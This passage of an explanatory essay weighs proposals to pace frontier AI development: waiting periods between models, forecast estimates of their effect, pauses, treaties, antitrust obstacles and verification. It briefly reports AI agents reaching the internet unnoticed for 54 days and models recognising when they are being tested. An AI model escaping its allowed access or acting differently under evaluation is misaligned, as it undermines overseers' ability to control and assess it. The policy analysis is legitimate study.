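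OpenAI's position is similar in tone but less specific. When Amodei's first essay came out, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements and said companies did not need to wait for legislation before starting. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Musk and Hassabis also responded favourably. OpenAI has since held back a model and paused some training, but it did so in response to problems it had found, not on a schedule set in advance.

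President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". On 29 September, however, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

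These commitments could make a later slowdown easier to check, but they do not slow development. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Why a six-week delay gains only days

The AI Futures Project estimated how Anthropic's measures would change the project's forecasts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that delaying the pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

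The delay gains so little time because research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep running experiments and finding better algorithms, and the new model will benefit from those discoveries when its training starts. The chips set aside for pretraining can do other work. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help. If that model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, getting it 42 days late loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. The 6% is only an illustration, and Lifland's estimate comes from a more detailed simulation.

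A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, and each one contributes more than the last as AI takes over the research. If a model would double the pace of research, each week without it reduces progress by one week's worth at the old pace.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks to a SAR and 4 weeks to TED-AI |
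| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months to a SAR and 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |

The last row's assumptions are generous, since Congress is unlikely to pass such a law by January and Amodei would apply the wait only to significantly more capable models. Even so, the resulting delay is well short of the extra year or two he hopes for. The wait delays TED-AI by a little less than twice its own length. If that ratio held for longer waits, delaying TED-AI by a year would require a wait of six or seven months. Amodei's proposal would allow an agency to impose a wait that long, but someone would have to decide to do so while rivals were catching up.

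The estimates also depend on the assumptions behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts. If AI is speeding up research less than the project thinks, each wait would prevent less progress, but there would also be more time to begin with.

### Slowing down, pausing or signing a treaty

Lifland supports most of Amodei's proposals but thinks they are not ambitious enough. He does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, so he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely.

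The strongest argument for pacing is that it can start now. A single company can adopt a waiting period without a treaty, and new laws can extend it to other companies. Meanwhile, researchers keep getting better models to study, and the public keeps getting AI's benefits. Those benefits matter to people like Amodei, who says his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If alignment research is only a year or two behind capabilities, pacing could give it enough time to catch up.

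Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, which is difficult while American companies race ahead. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to reach superintelligence whatever the consequences, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, and the government would look for ways to slow China down. Under this plan, even a pause of only months could be useful, because its main purpose is to make a longer delay possible.

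An international agreement could gain the most time, possibly the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using current, safe AI applications. The AI Futures Project also has a roadmap, *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo discussed on Lawfare's podcast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the roadmap would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the example above, where superintelligence would otherwise arrive around the middle of 2030, this delay would leave enough time even for an alignment effort that needed ten more years.

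A treaty's weakness is that governments must agree to it before the danger arrives. If a SAR appears in 2027, they have about a year. The July statement by AI company employees shows some support for preparing early, but Shengjia Zhao, who commented on it, warned that a badly implemented system could make things worse.

### Rivals, China and stolen models

If the leading company stops alone, someone else will eventually build what it would have built. Anthropic made this argument earlier in 2026, in a passage Stephen Downes quotes in a commentary on Amodei's first essay. Anthropic said a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider public deliberation that is missing.

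One of StanislavKrym's readers used invented numbers to consider whether Anthropic should drop out of the AI race. If AI goes well 80% of the time when Anthropic develops it first, and 60% of the time when a rival does, Anthropic makes things worse by dropping out. But every company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation, and they cannot all be right. If they all slowed down, the odds might rise above 80%, but no company has a reason to slow down first.

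By Amodei's account, the leading US companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. These leads limit how much time a slowdown can gain if everyone else continues at the same speed:

| Who slows down | Most time the world usually gains |
|---|---|
| The leading US company | A few months |
| All US companies | 6–12 months |
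| US and Chinese companies | As long as the agreement lasts and no other country catches up |

Amodei's extra year or two is therefore longer than the usual American lead. To get it without China's agreement, the United States would have to increase the lead or slow China down. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills he supports, including AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. That lead could matter more during a takeoff, because AI systems doing research need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. But a country that expects to lose the race also has more reason to steal the leader's technology.

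Theft could eliminate the lead overnight. A government that stole the weights of the best American model would not have to wait for its own companies to catch up, and the Americans would lose any time they had planned to spend on safety. This is why Christiano wants companies to hold back some improvements until they can protect them. The risk of theft also makes the six-week delay more useful than its effect on the forecasts suggests, because Anthropic can use all six weeks to improve its security before the new weights exist and can be stolen.

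Some critics question the race itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This is a strong argument against giving up safety to stay a few months ahead. It is less helpful in deciding whether to give up the whole lead, since Bauschard also wants democracies to remain able to defend themselves.

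### Antitrust law

Competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. Amodei foresaw this difficulty in his first essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable.

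*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the employees' statement in July. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI "could kill us all", but only if private agreements between profit-seeking companies determine how safe it is.

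If the plaintiffs are right, the law allows each company to slow down on its own, which is the kind of slowdown companies are least willing to attempt, but forbids them from agreeing to slow down together, which would protect each from being overtaken by the others. A statutory limit on the pace of development would avoid this problem, because companies would be obeying a law instead of an agreement with their competitors. Embedded evaluators would also avoid it, because each company can invite them separately.

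*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and suggests how to structure safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Altman's statement that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption partly supports Hanley and Rao, since much safety work requires no agreement about speed. But it does not help with Amodei's second step, which includes limits on the rate of progress.

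### Checking that companies comply

A limit on large pretraining runs is much easier to check than a waiting period, because such runs occupy many chips for a long time. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector has to know which model the researchers are using, what they are using it for, and whether it is "significantly" better than the last one. Only someone with access to the company's internal systems could find this out, which is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment.

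Karpf objects that the bank supervisors Amodei offers as a precedent are in the banks only because the government requires it. He also argues that someone with the same skills as Anthropic's staff, working in the same building for a fifth of the pay, will eventually apply for a job there. This concern seems realistic, since METR disclosed that a member of its team had turned down an offer from Anthropic. Amodei proposed in his second essay that access be required by law, which answers the first objection but not the one about pay.

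Lifland instead prefers a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research and development. This would slow progress directly, because experiments need chips. Regulators could also measure computing use without deciding whether a model was safe enough, which he thinks the present science of risk assessment cannot settle. However, researchers could still find better algorithms with the chips they had left, and regulators would have to distinguish research from customer use.

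Verification between countries is harder still. Scher and colleagues make it a central part of their proposed agreement because the parties would not trust one another. Inspectors could look for large training runs in data centres, but they would struggle to detect a promising idea for a new algorithm, which can fit in a notebook. The United States and China have not yet got further than a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

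### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei's question from 2023 still applies, because a delay that nobody uses for safety work leaves alignment as far behind as before. During a waiting period, researchers can examine a finished model before it helps build another. If they find a serious fault, the company can correct it without having to trace its effects through a line of successors.

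The wait has to be long enough for developers to notice a problem and respond to it. OpenAI took 54 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet. Anthropic's 14-day wait would have ended 40 days before that, and a 60-day wait would have left six days to respond.

Moving people to safety work can also help, even if development is not slowed. One hundred people do about 11.5 person-years of work in six weeks and 100 in a year. The added work shortens the time that alignment still needs, although newcomers to the field would take time to become useful and could not speed up every kind of research.

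The timing of a slowdown also matters. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that researchers would learn more from a month studying very capable models than from a month studying weak ones, so a company with only a few months of lead should save them until shortly before its models become dangerous. Waiting would also leave less time for unused chips to accumulate. But the company would have to recognise the right moment even though models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and then stop when the next model looked most valuable. Lifland's plan to pause as soon as possible avoids this problem and leaves more time for diplomacy, but it uses up some of the American lead on models from which researchers may learn less.
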